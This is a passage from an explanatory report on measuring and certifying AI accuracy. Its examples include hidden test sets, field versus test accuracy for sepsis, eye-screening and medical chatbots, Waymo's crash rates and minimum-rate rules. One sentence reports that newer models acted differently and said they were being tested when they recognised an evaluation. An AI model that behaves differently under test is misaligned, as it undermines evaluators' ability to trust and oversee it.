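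An accredited laboratory has shown another body that it is competent to run particular tests. It can select the test cases itself and keep them from the company. But if the company pays the laboratory and can choose another, its system can fail at three laboratories and the company can publish only the result from the fourth. A public register in which laboratories record every test before they start would make this much harder. There may also be few laboratories to choose from. Schweighofer and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the existing accredited schemes concentrated on management practices or on individual aspects of performance.

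NIST's face-recognition evaluation shows how a government can run a hidden test. Developers send in their software, and NIST runs it on its own images and publishes the results. NIST's older test plan, *Concept, Evaluation Plan and API*, opened the evaluation to any organisation in the world at no charge, which matters to small firms. The test can also be far larger than most companies could afford. For a 2019 study of differences between population groups, NIST tested nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. The evaluation continues, and two companies entered it for the first time in March 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

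Hiding the images only partly answers Nessler and colleagues' objection to fixed test sets. A developer still learns a little from each score, although the four-month limit slows this down. NIST's images also come from particular settings, such as visa applications and police mugshots, so a police force can't tell from a good score how well the software will work with its own street cameras.

In July 2026, NIST launched a similar programme for other kinds of AI. Developers cannot see the datasets, and outside experts can contribute their own, as PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports. The programme begins with image analysis in three fields, including quantum science, according to Bordoloi's *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* (2026).

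A health ministry could do the same for prescriptions. Each year it could collect 3,000 new ones, have pharmacists read them twice, and test every company's software on them. The ministry would pay for the checking once, and a small company would get as large a test as its biggest competitor. Because the prescriptions would be new each year, having the previous year's set would be little help in cheating.

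## Why accuracy in use differs from accuracy on a test

The prescription software in the last section could pass a 3,000-case test honestly and still be less accurate in the pharmacy that buys it. The local doctors may write differently, the scanner may be older, and a busy pharmacist may accept readings that should have been checked. Some of the clearest evidence of such gaps comes from medicine, because hospital records often show later who was ill.

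### Different patients

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that supplies hospitals with patient-record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In 2021 University of Michigan researchers published an outside test of the model, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covering 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and this was substantially worse than Epic had reported. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the model missed two-thirds of the sepsis patients and often raised false alarms. Epic disputed the study.

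Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on hospitals' billing codes to identify cases. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were too imprecise to be clinically meaningful, according to University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Billing codes are also a poor guide to when sepsis began, which matters for an early warning. Another problem was that the model's inputs included antibiotics. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection, so the model could be credited with predicting what they already suspected.

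The model also did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Outside tests of this one product have given areas under the curve from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. Any single published rate would have misled many of the hospitals, even if an independent laboratory had measured it.

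Epic released a rebuilt sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the model on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, using the scores it produced during real care. They compared the health systems using, for each one, the cut-off score that found 60% of its sepsis cases.

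| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that finds 60% of cases (scores run from 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

Epic's own tests at three sites had given scores of 0.83 to 0.86. The field results were within or above that range at three of the four health systems and just below it at Michigan, so the company's claim was fair this time. The new model also did better than the original at every site. Epic says that in August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using it and more than 100 were still using the old one.

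A hospital still could not have relied on another hospital's settings. If Michigan had used Emory's cut-off of 37, it would have missed more sepsis cases than Emory did. The model seems to do better on patients who already have sepsis when they arrive than on those who develop it during a long and complicated stay. Michigan and Oregon, both large specialist centres, had more patients in the second group.

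The last row of the table shows how much the result depends on which patients are counted. Epic advises against using the new model's scores in a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. If those patients count as missed, the model found about 42 of every 100 sepsis patients at Michigan, not 60. Patients who have sepsis within an hour of arriving may not need a prediction, but few readers of "finds 60% of cases" would guess that the figure excludes them.

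### Inputs the system cannot read

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, so clinics photograph patients' eyes to catch the damage early. Google developed a system that reads these photographs and studied it with Thailand's Ministry of Public Health in clinics in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces (Google, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed the work and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They found that social and environmental conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work.

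Accuracy can be lower in use than on a test because some photographs are too dark or blurred to grade. In an invented example, a maker tests its software on 1,000 clear photographs, and it reads 950 correctly. In a clinic, 200 of the next 1,000 patients' photographs are unusable, and the software reads 95% of the rest correctly, so only 760 of the 1,000 patients get a correct answer. The maker can still report 95% if it leaves out the unusable photographs, but those 200 patients need another photograph or a visit to a specialist.

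*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study, followed 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7% accurate at detecting retinal disease that threatened sight. This figure is fairly reliable because retina specialists supplied the reference answers. Regional specialists also looked at every image as a safety measure, so the study doesn't show what would happen if a clinic relied on the software alone.

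In the same study, 2,412 patients (31.5%) got a referral, for reasons including ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. A clinic deciding whether to buy the system would need that figure as much as the 94.7%, because someone has to see every referred patient.

### People using the system

Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial of how well chatbots help the public with medical decisions. Working with doctors, they wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. They first gave the scenarios directly to three language models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They then recruited 1,298 people in Britain, who had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it. Some used one of the models, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. These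 are the results in Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026):

| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people using a model did no better than the control group. They may have done worse, since participants who used search tools identified the problem more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*.

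A company could have misled people using only the results from the models working alone. It could truthfully have advertised 95% accuracy at naming conditions, but a sick person mostly needs to know what to do next, such as whether to call an ambulance, and the models got that right only 56% of the time.

The researchers examined about 30 conversations closely. People often left out important details, and small differences in wording could change the advice. Two participants described the same bleeding on the brain to GPT-4o. One wrote of having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and was correctly advised to get help immediately. The other wrote of a "terrible headache" and got a suggestion to rest in a dark room. In other conversations, the model named the right condition but the participant ignored it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving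 medical advice* (2026) adds that the models often mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart.

The participants were acting out a script. Somebody with a real headache knows how suddenly it began, but may also be too frightened to describe it well, so real patients could do better or worse than the participants did. The models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge, but that may not help much because lack of knowledge was not the main problem.

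*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of frontier models on 1,000 simulated headache consultations. With a complete history, the models recognised in 5.2% of cases that they could not yet decide. With only a fifth of the information, that figure rose to just 13.8%, though a doctor who knew so little would normally ask more questions. Simulated patients are a weaker test than real ones, but the result suggests that the problem persists in models newer than GPT-4o.

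A certifier should therefore test a public chatbot by having people use it, since the chatbot could be far more accurate alone than in use. The Oxford researchers compare such tests to clinical trials of new medicines. They cost more than running a list of questions through a model, and they have to include the kinds of people who will use the product. A trial with medical students would probably overstate how accurate the chatbot is when the public uses it.

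### Test questions unlike the task

Random sampling keeps a test close to real use only if the tester has a list of real cases to draw from. Testers of language models often have no such list. In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks. The experts checked the benchmarks for construct validity, the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to measure.

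Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. About 41% used constructed tasks at least in part, such as questions about fictional conversations. Only 17% drew any items at random from a defined range of tasks, and 12% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. Just over half of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score would not show how well a model handles awkward ones.

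The format of the answers can matter as much as the questions. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) found that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies. The prompts required the tool to choose one of four letters without asking questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

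Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, examined how much the test format mattered. They used other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region. In one asthma case, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right answer in none of 25 multiple-choice attempts, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when it could answer in its own words. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time in both formats.

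Realistic tests do not always give better scores. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also ran the original study's 60 basic cases through six models. Overall accuracy was 81.8% with the original prompts and 78.7% when they rewrote the cases as ordinary messages and let the models answer freely. On the emergencies, the share of answers that were not urgent enough rose from 17% to 50%. All the free answers marked as not urgent enough recommended being seen the same day, but the scoring scale had no same-day option, and the graders counted them as "within 24 to 48 hours".

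Neither version measures what happens in a real conversation. In 60% of the free answers, the advice depended on something the patient was asked to check or report, but no patient could reply in these tests. The original 52% also comes from only four basic cases, each in 16 variants, so the 64 results are far from independent.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When the UK AI Security Institute replayed a cybersecurity scenario for *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), newer Claude models attacked less and said more often that they were being tested.

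### Drift

A system's accuracy can change after launch even if the software stays the same, because the conditions in which it is used change. This is called drift. For example, the prescription software would encounter names of drugs that came on the market after its maker trained it. A maker can plan for this by retesting the software on recent prescriptions.

Drift is harder to detect when the system changes the behaviour of the people around it. Wong and colleagues used a definition of sepsis that requires signs of organ damage and a suspected infection, and that counts an infection as suspected if doctors took a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alert makes a doctor look again at a patient with failing kidneys, take a culture and start antibiotics, the patient then counts as a sepsis case and the alert as correct, partly because of the alert itself. If the doctor had ignored the alert,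 it would have counted as a false alarm.

If an alert prompts a doctor to treat an infection before it damages any organs, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis, and the useful alert is counted as a mistake. A hospital where doctors respond quickly to alerts could therefore report a worse accuracy rate than one where they respond slowly.

Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the hospitals introduced the new model, which suggests the effect there was small. Doctors at all four health systems were already receiving alerts from the old model, so the change was less abrupt than a first launch. The researchers describe this kind of drift as a widely recognised problem with no standard solution.

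### How common the gaps are

The sepsis model and the Thai screening system both have good field results, so a buyer can't correct every advertised rate by subtracting a fixed number of points. A study comparing claimed and field accuracy across hundreds of products would be a better guide, but there is little evidence to base one on. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a review of 519 evaluations of language models in medicine, up to early 2024. Only 5% of those evaluations used data from real patient care. A second review covered 4,609 studies up to late 2025 and found 19 randomised trials that used real-world data and followed patients forward in time.

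The published cases may not be typical either. Striking failures are easier to publish than unremarkable successes, but companies have little reason to announce disappointing results from their own customers. These biases work in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is stronger.

### Measuring a rate in the field

The usual first step is a pilot, in which a few sites use the system under supervision. Pilots tend to leave out the hardest cases. Sivanathan and colleagues describe one in which AMIE, a conversational diagnostic system, took the medical histories of 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. Clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care. Each patient had one main complaint, spoke English and used a computer, and a doctor watching the conversation could stop it. These precautions were sensible for a first trial, but the results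 can't show how the system would handle an emergency.

A filter inside the software can have the same effect. Another study in the same paper reports that an AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 patient visits. That figure covers only cases where the system's confidence was above a set level. The match rate was 87.0% in the cases left out. A clinic that uses the same filter will get the 96.3% rate, but it also needs to know how many patients the filter sends back to a doctor.

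The most reliable way to measure a system's accuracy after launch is to have experts judge the same cases without seeing its answers, then compare the two. Reviewing every case is expensive, so most operators would have to review a random sample. The sample needs to include all-clears as well as alarms, because a hospital that reviews only alarms won't find the patients the system missed.

Hospitals can also run a model silently, recording its scores without showing them to staff, so that its alerts can't change the outcome. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both sepsis models this way, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. In practice, silent running is mostly an option before launch.

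Incident reports are cheaper and catch rare disasters that a sample would miss. But they are a poor source for an error rate, because people report only the errors they notice, and often nobody knows how many cases went well. A study of an AI adviser in 16 Kenyan primary-care clinics, which Sivanathan and colleagues also discuss, illustrates what reports can miss. The adviser's guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, yet 7.8% of visits included an actively harmful recommendation. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, at least in part, in 59% of those visits, or about 4.6% of all visits. A follow-up review found that no patient had come to harm as a result, so a system that relied on reports of patient injuries would have recorded none of these errors.

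All of these methods depend on eventually learning the right answer. Hospital records show sepsis only in patients whom doctors tested and treated for it. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors recognise 90 of them. The model flags 58 of those 90, and two of the ten whom the doctors missed. The hospital will calculate a sensitivity of 58 out of 90, or 64%, from its records. The true figure is 60%, and the hospital will count the eight patients whom both the doctors and the model missed as correct all-clears.

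In hiring and lending, companies don't learn how the applicants they rejected would have done. A company could accept a few low-scoring applicants at random to find out, and a bank might barely be able to afford the losses. Few people would agree to release prisoners on the same basis.

### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities and publishes how often they crash. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's latest result, that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June.

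The previous update, which covered 220 million miles up to March 2026, gives enough detail to work out the numbers behind such a claim. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*, reports 707 fewer injury crashes, also a reduction of 82%.

crashes expected from human drivers = 707 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 862

crashes involving Waymo's cars ≈ 862 − 707 = 155

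Waymo had about 0.7 injury crashes per million miles, compared with about 3.9 for human drivers. With 155 crashes, chance has little effect on the result. If the human figure is exact, the true reduction in the crash rate is probably between 79% and 85%.

The figure for serious injuries is more impressive but less certain. Waymo estimates that its cars had 94% fewer of these crashes than human drivers would have had, or about three instead of 50. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 82% to 99%.

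Waymo computed these figures itself and chose the method and the human benchmark, which would be a serious weakness if nobody could check the work. But Waymo (2025) provides data files so that outside researchers can reproduce the results or do their own analysis. It also publishes margins of error and charts individual cities only if its cars have driven enough miles there. It updates the figures on the timetable of a federal order on crash reporting. A serious crash would be hard to hide from the regulator, the police and the people in the other car, whereas a missed case of sepsis can go unnoticed.

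The comparison uses the average crash rate of human drivers where Waymo operates and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. That average includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or texting. A city deciding whether to allow driverless taxis could reasonably use it, because those drivers are on its roads. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi would want to know the crash rate of professional drivers, which may well be lower.

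Waymo says its human benchmarks are for surface streets, so the 82% is not a good guide to safety on freeways. The comparison could also be distorted to Waymo's disadvantage, because human drivers look safer than they are if people don't report some minor injury crashes and the benchmark doesn't adjust for that.

A self-driving car's crash rate measures harm rather than accuracy. If the car stops for no reason and blocks an ambulance, it has made a bad mistake that the crash rate doesn't count. The crash rate is still more useful to most people than an accuracy rate, because nobody could say what "99% correct" would mean for driving across a city.

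### Which rate belongs on a certificate

A new product has no field rate, so its first certificate can state only a test rate. Tests also make products easier to compare, because a laboratory can give them all the same cases, whereas field rates depend on who the customers are. If two companies sold identical sepsis software, one mostly to cancer hospitals and the other to small community hospitals, the first would probably have the worse field rate. A rule that rewarded good field rates would encourage companies to avoid customers with difficult cases, who may need the software most.

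But the test rate alone would have badly misled people in the Oxford trial. It is probably best to put the test rate on the certificate at launch, marked "not yet measured in use", and to require a field rate at renewal. Certifiers of management systems already return for regular audits, so they are used to this kind of timetable. A product for the general public should be tested with real users before launch, because a year is a long time to wait if people are relying on it for medical advice.

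If there is more than one site, the field rate should be a range across them. For the updated Epic model, it might read: "During use at four US health systems from 2023 to 2025, between 13 and 26 of every 100 patients flagged had sepsis, at a setting that found 60% of the sepsis cases tested." An average of about 20 would hide how much the results vary between sites.

Small companies would find it harder than large ones to measure accuracy in use, because they have fewer customers and the customers hold the records that show who was ill. A certifier could accept a wide margin of error from a company with only two hospitals as customers, as long as the certificate states the margin. Where nobody can learn the true outcomes, as in hiring, the certificate could give the share of inputs the system could not read and the share of its decisions that users overruled. A sudden rise in either would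 be a reason to investigate, although neither is an error rate.

A hospital would still need to run its own check. Wong and colleagues recommend local testing, even though the new model's results were in line with Epic's claims, because a hospital can't tell from the range whether its own alerts will be right 13% or 26% of the time.

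## Rules that set a minimum rate, and how a minimum could be chosen

A hospital that finds that 13% of its sepsis software's alerts are right still has to decide whether that is good enough. A minimum rate settles this in advance for every hospital. Few rules for AI set one, but four that do, or did until recently, are specific enough to compare.

| Rule | What testers measure | Minimum or limit | Who tests | What failure costs |
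|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia's police face-recognition law (until July 2026) | How often the software finds the right person | At least 98% | NIST | Police may not use the algorithm |
| FIDO Alliance certification of fingerprint and face readers | Strangers accepted; owners rejected; fakes accepted | At most 1%, 7% and 7% for one 2025 certificate | Accredited laboratories | No certificate, so no place in higher-security products |
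| US trial of the eye-disease system IDx-DR | Sensitivity; specificity | 85%; 82.5% | The maker, with outside experts supplying the right answers | No permission to sell |
| China's standard for generative AI services | Acceptable answers; forbidden questions refused; ordinary questions refused | At least 90%; at least 95%; at most 5% | The provider, or a firm it hires | Difficulty registering the service |

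### Virginia's 98%

In July 2021, Virginia barred local police from using face recognition. In April 2022, legislators replaced the ban with a law that allowed 14 uses, such as identifying a suspect or a missing person. The Security Industry Association's *Virginia’s New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022) calls this law the most stringent of its kind in the country, and says no other state had required NIST to evaluate the software that police use. The association represents the industry that sells the technology, and it welcomed the law.

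The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; approval; penalty*, which covers campus police, required an algorithm to achieve "at least 98 percent true positives" on one or more relevant NIST datasets. It also required "minimal performance variations" by race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender, but set no numerical limit on them. The law does not explain why the minimum was 98%. The Security Industry Association noted that NIST's programme was not set up to certify an accuracy standard, so state officials had to turn NIST's research results into a pass mark themselves.

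The Virginia Department of General Services' *DPS Directive* (2025) approved algorithms that reached 98% accuracy on five of NIST's one-to-one datasets or three of its one-to-many datasets. A one-to-one test asks whether two photographs show the same person, as at a passport gate. A one-to-many test searches a database for a face, as when a detective has a picture of an unknown suspect. An algorithm could therefore qualify on one-to-one tests alone, even though police seldom make that kind of comparison.

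The directive also sets no limit on false matches. Its list of approved algorithms refers to NIST results at "R=1, T=0", which means that a search counts as a success if the right person comes first in the results, however low the similarity score. Without a minimum score, the software always puts somebody first, even if the person police want is not in the database. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches, and the right person is in the database for 400 of them. Software that exactly meets the 98% minimum will put the right person first 392 times. In the other 608 searches, the top result will be the wrong person.

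Virginia dealt with that risk differently, by forbidding police to use a match as grounds for a search or arrest warrant.

The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council's *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), a summary for prosecutors and police, misstates the 98% rule. It says the software had to reach 98% "across all demographic groups", which would have been much stricter than the actual law. The same document lists the law as expiring on 1 July 2026, so the 98% is no longer a current requirement in Virginia. The campus-police section that took effect that day has no accuracy figure and bars campus police from buying or deploying face recognition unless a statute expressly allows it.

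The 98% minimum was hardly tested, because few Virginia police departments used face recognition. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no department had reported using it in 2023 or 2024. In a follow-up survey, 151 of 154 departments said they had not used it. The other three had used it without reporting it, two to protect investigations and one because it did not know it had to report. Of the 132 departments that had never considered face recognition, 67 cited a lack of money and 57 said the idea had not come up. Only eight mentioned the burden of the state's policy and reporting rules. The minimum therefore can't be credited with preventing wrongful arrests, and there is little sign that it discouraged departments from using the technology.

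### Three limits for a fingerprint reader

The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that writes standards for signing in without a password, certifies the parts of a device that recognise a fingerprint or a face. Accredited independent laboratories do the testing, partly so that corporate customers don't have to check products themselves, according to Biometric Update's *FIDO Alliance launches biometric certification program to grow industry trust*.

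Biometric Update's *Elan gets Level 2 FIDO Biometric Component Certification from Fime* reports a laboratory's test results for one fingerprint reader. The reader accepted no strangers (the limit is 1%), rejected its rightful user 3.6% of the time (the limit is 7%), and accepted fewer than 1% of fakes in 2,100 attempts (the limit is 7%). Readers without a certificate can still be used in products at the FIDO Alliance's two lowest security levels, but not at level 3 or above.

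Setting several limits at once rules out the easiest ways to pass. A reader that lets everybody in never rejects its owner but fails the test with strangers, while one that lets nobody in keeps out strangers and fakes but fails the test with its owner. Virginia's rule had no opposing limit of this kind.

The FIDO Alliance has changed its limits and its tests. The revision history in its *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2020) shows that it changed the limit for rejecting the owner to 5% and the limit for fakes to 7%. The Alliance held Elan's reader to a looser limit of 7% for rejecting its owner, so it has either relaxed that limit since 2020 or applies different limits at different levels. According to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the Alliance added deepfake videos to the attacks in 2023 and an optional evaluation of differences between demographic groups in 2024.

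The Alliance sets a minimum and also makes some information public. Under the certification policy in FIDO Alliance (2024), a product's metadata has included the rate at which its reader accepts fakes since a revision in December 2021. This information is more useful to an engineer at a bank than to a person buying a phone.

### A goal for one trial

IDx-DR examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and gives a result without a doctor reading the images. Before its US trial, the company set goals of 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity for detecting more than mild disease. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, then judged the results.

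Michael Abràmoff, the company's founder, and colleagues published the trial in 2018. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary-care sites and could analyse the results of 819. An outside reading centre supplied the reference answers. The system found 173 of the 198 people with the disease (87.4%) and correctly cleared 556 of the 621 others (89.5%). The FDA authorised the system in April 2018. If the system had failed the trial, the company would probably have had to improve it and pay for another.

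The system scored above 85%, but the trial did not show that its true sensitivity was above 85%, because the 95% interval runs from about 82% to 91%. To show that, the system would have had to find about 177 of the 198. A rule that sets a minimum of 85% should therefore specify whether a product only has to score 85% in the test or the test has to establish that its true rate is at least 85%, which is a good deal harder.

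These goals applied to one product. The FDA's rules for later devices of the same type require makers to measure sensitivity and specificity but do not set a common minimum for either. A later product for different patients could therefore face a different minimum.

### China's question banks

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025 took effect in November 2025 and covers generative AI services for the public. The "T" marks it as recommended, but providers have to submit a safety assessment when they register such a service, and the standard describes what that assessment should contain. The standard's pass rates match those in a technical document the same standards committee issued in 2024.

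The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and draws at least 1,000 at random. At least 90% of the service's answers must be acceptable. The provider also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the service should refuse and another of at least 500 that it should answer, and draws at least 300 from each. The service must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first bank and no more than 5% of those drawn from the second.

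An answer is "acceptable" if it avoids 31 listed risks, which include inciting people to overthrow the state, discrimination and, for some sensitive services, inaccuracy. This standard is quite different from accuracy. A chatbot could pass while getting many historical dates wrong, and could fail for giving true answers to political questions.

The two refusal rates work well together because a chatbot that refuses everything would meet the 95% minimum but break the 5% limit. However, the provider may write the questions and mark the answers itself, so it can pass by asking easy ones.

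### Working out a minimum from costs

A regulator who wants something better than a round number can start from the harm that errors do. For a system that looks for an illness:

expected harm per case = (base rate × miss rate × cost of a miss) + ((1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm)

The harm from each kind of error can be measured in any unit, because the comparison depends only on how many false alarms are as bad as one miss. The regulator then requires a new system to do no more expected harm than current practice.

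Of the 10,000 people in the first section, 100 are ill. Suppose doctors now find 80 of the ill people and wrongly flag 495 healthy ones, a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%. A company offers software with a specificity of only 90%, so it will wrongly flag 990 healthy people. The software has to make up for the 495 extra false alarms by finding more of the ill people than the doctors do.

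If one miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the 495 extra false alarms are as bad as 4.95 misses. The software must therefore find about five more ill people than the doctors do, or 85 of the 100. The formula gives the same answer. With a false alarm costing 1 and a miss costing 100, the expected harm of present practice is:

0.01 × 0.20 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.2495

For the software it is:

0.01 × miss rate × 100 + 0.99 × 0.10 × 1 = miss rate + 0.099

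The miss rate can be at most 0.2495 − 0.099 = 0.1505, so the sensitivity has to be at least 84.95%.

If a miss is instead only 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the software would have to find 24.75 more ill people to make up for the same 495 false alarms. The doctors miss only 20, so even perfect sensitivity would not be enough.

The same steps give the minimum for other cases:

minimum sensitivity = present sensitivity + (rise in false-alarm rate × (1 − base rate)) ÷ (base rate × cost ratio)

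Here the cost ratio is the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. The table shows the result for this software at three base rates.

| One miss is as bad as | 1% ill | 5% ill | 20% ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 false alarms | No sensitivity is enough | 84.8% | 81.0% |
| 50 false alarms | 89.9% | 81.9% | 80.4% |
| 100 false alarms | 85.0% | 81.0% | 80.2% |
| 500 false alarms | 81.0% | 80.2% | 80.0% |

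People can disagree widely about how serious a missed case is and still agree on the minimum for a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill. In a screening programme, where few people are ill, whether the software can be used at all depends on how serious they think a missed case is.

These minimums apply to the software's true rate, so the pass mark in a test has to be higher to allow for chance. If the minimum is 85%, software tested on 300 ill people would need to detect the illness in about 266 of them, or 88.7%, to pass.

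The calculation adds up everyone's harm, which can hide a loss for a small group. Suppose five of the 100 ill people are under 40, and doctors now find four of them. Software that found 85 of the 95 older people and one of the five younger ones would pass with a total of 86, although younger patients would be much worse off. A regulator would have to repeat the calculation for each group that is large enough to test, and look closely at the groups that are too small.

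One of the 15 experts interviewed for *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (Fresz, Göbels and colleagues, 2024) suggested that AI might have to be judged by its expected results. On this view, using a system makes sense if it is expected to reduce traffic injuries and deaths. The expert saw this as a big change from present certification, which sets a threshold for a value such as safety and checks that the product meets it.

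### Who decides how bad a miss is?

No experiment can show whether a missed illness is as bad as 20 false alarms or 100. A minimum rate therefore contains a value judgement, which readers can't see if they are given only a figure like "85%". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues make this objection in detail, describing four choices behind any verdict that a system is accurate enough: which measures to use, how to balance them, how to measure them (including on whom), and where to set the threshold.

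Virginia's rule shows how much the three choices made before setting the minimum can matter. Officials measured only true positives, which amounts to giving false matches no weight in the formula. They let an algorithm qualify on a handful of datasets, even if it did badly on others. They then set the minimum at 98%. A law with a 95% minimum, a limit on false matches and a test on police photographs might well have protected the public better.

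The objection is correct, but it applies just as much when there is no minimum. In the first section, a hospital lowered its system's cut-off and found five more ill people, but also got 495 more false alarms. Whoever makes that change is treating a miss as at least as bad as 99 false alarms, even if they haven't thought about it. If no regulator sets a figure, the maker will usually make this judgement, as it largely does under the EU AI Act's requirement of an "appropriate" level. The maker suffers neither the misses nor the false alarms, and it wants to sell the system. Doctors who get too many alerts will complain to the maker, but patients whose illness the system missed may never find out.

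A regulator can at least publish the cost ratio and let people argue about it. Paul and Nandy propose something similar for companies that have to meet the AI Act's vague standards. Their proposal concerns robustness, but it would work for accuracy too:

threshold = the higher of (a floor for the field) and (the level the provider claimed − the loss it says is tolerable)

If a company claims 96% accuracy, tolerates a loss of two points, and works in a field with a floor of 95%, its threshold is 95%. It has to record all three numbers and where they came from, so that an assessor can challenge them. But a company that wants an easy threshold can claim a lower rate, and then the floor is the only protection. Somebody outside the company still has to set that floor.

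A regulator could avoid stating a cost ratio by setting separate minimums for sensitivity and specificity, as in the IDx-DR trial. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues reply that deciding how strict to make each minimum involves the same trade-off. Separate minimums can also exclude the better product. If the minimums are 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, a system with 84% sensitivity and 99% specificity fails, while one that just meets both minimums passes. If 1% of people are ill and a miss is as bad as 100 false alarms, the system that passes does almost twice as much harm as the one that fails.

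### One figure for many uses

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues conclude that "uniform thresholds cannot work" for the AI Act's high-risk systems. The table above supports this conclusion, since the same software needs a sensitivity of 85% in a screening programme and just over 80% in a specialist clinic.

The alternative is to set a separate minimum for each use. The IDx-DR goals covered one disease, in one kind of patient, in primary care. The melanoma example in Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggests how to set such minimums. If software replaces the yearly skin checks that dermatologists give high-risk patients, it should do better than the dermatologists. If it only adds a check for people who would otherwise see a general practitioner, it can do worse than the dermatologists and still help. They also mention reasons to demand more of a machine than of a person, such as the difficulty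 of contesting its decisions.

A minimum based on human performance could require a system to match the average doctor or the best one, and to do so on every measure or only overall. The natural comparison is with the care patients actually get, including care from tired doctors at the end of a shift. A patient who now sees an excellent specialist could still get worse care from a system that met this standard, which is a reason to let patients keep seeing the specialist. Under the expected-harm rule, a system wouldn't have to match doctors on every measure, because it could do worse on one kind of error if it did sufficiently better on the other.

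Setting a minimum accuracy rate for each use takes a lot of work, because someone has to measure current practice, find cases with reliable answers and consult the people whom the errors affect. In hiring, it is usually impossible because employers rarely learn the right answers. A regulator could sensibly begin with medical screening and identity checks, where good tests exist, and use other kinds of rules for hiring.

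Companies might welcome some of these requirements. The experts in Fresz and colleagues' study repeatedly called for clear requirements, such as specific metrics, because companies otherwise cannot tell whether they comply. These experts may not be typical, since they all came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland and were contacts of the researchers. Specifying a metric is also easier than setting a minimum score.

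### Aiming at the test

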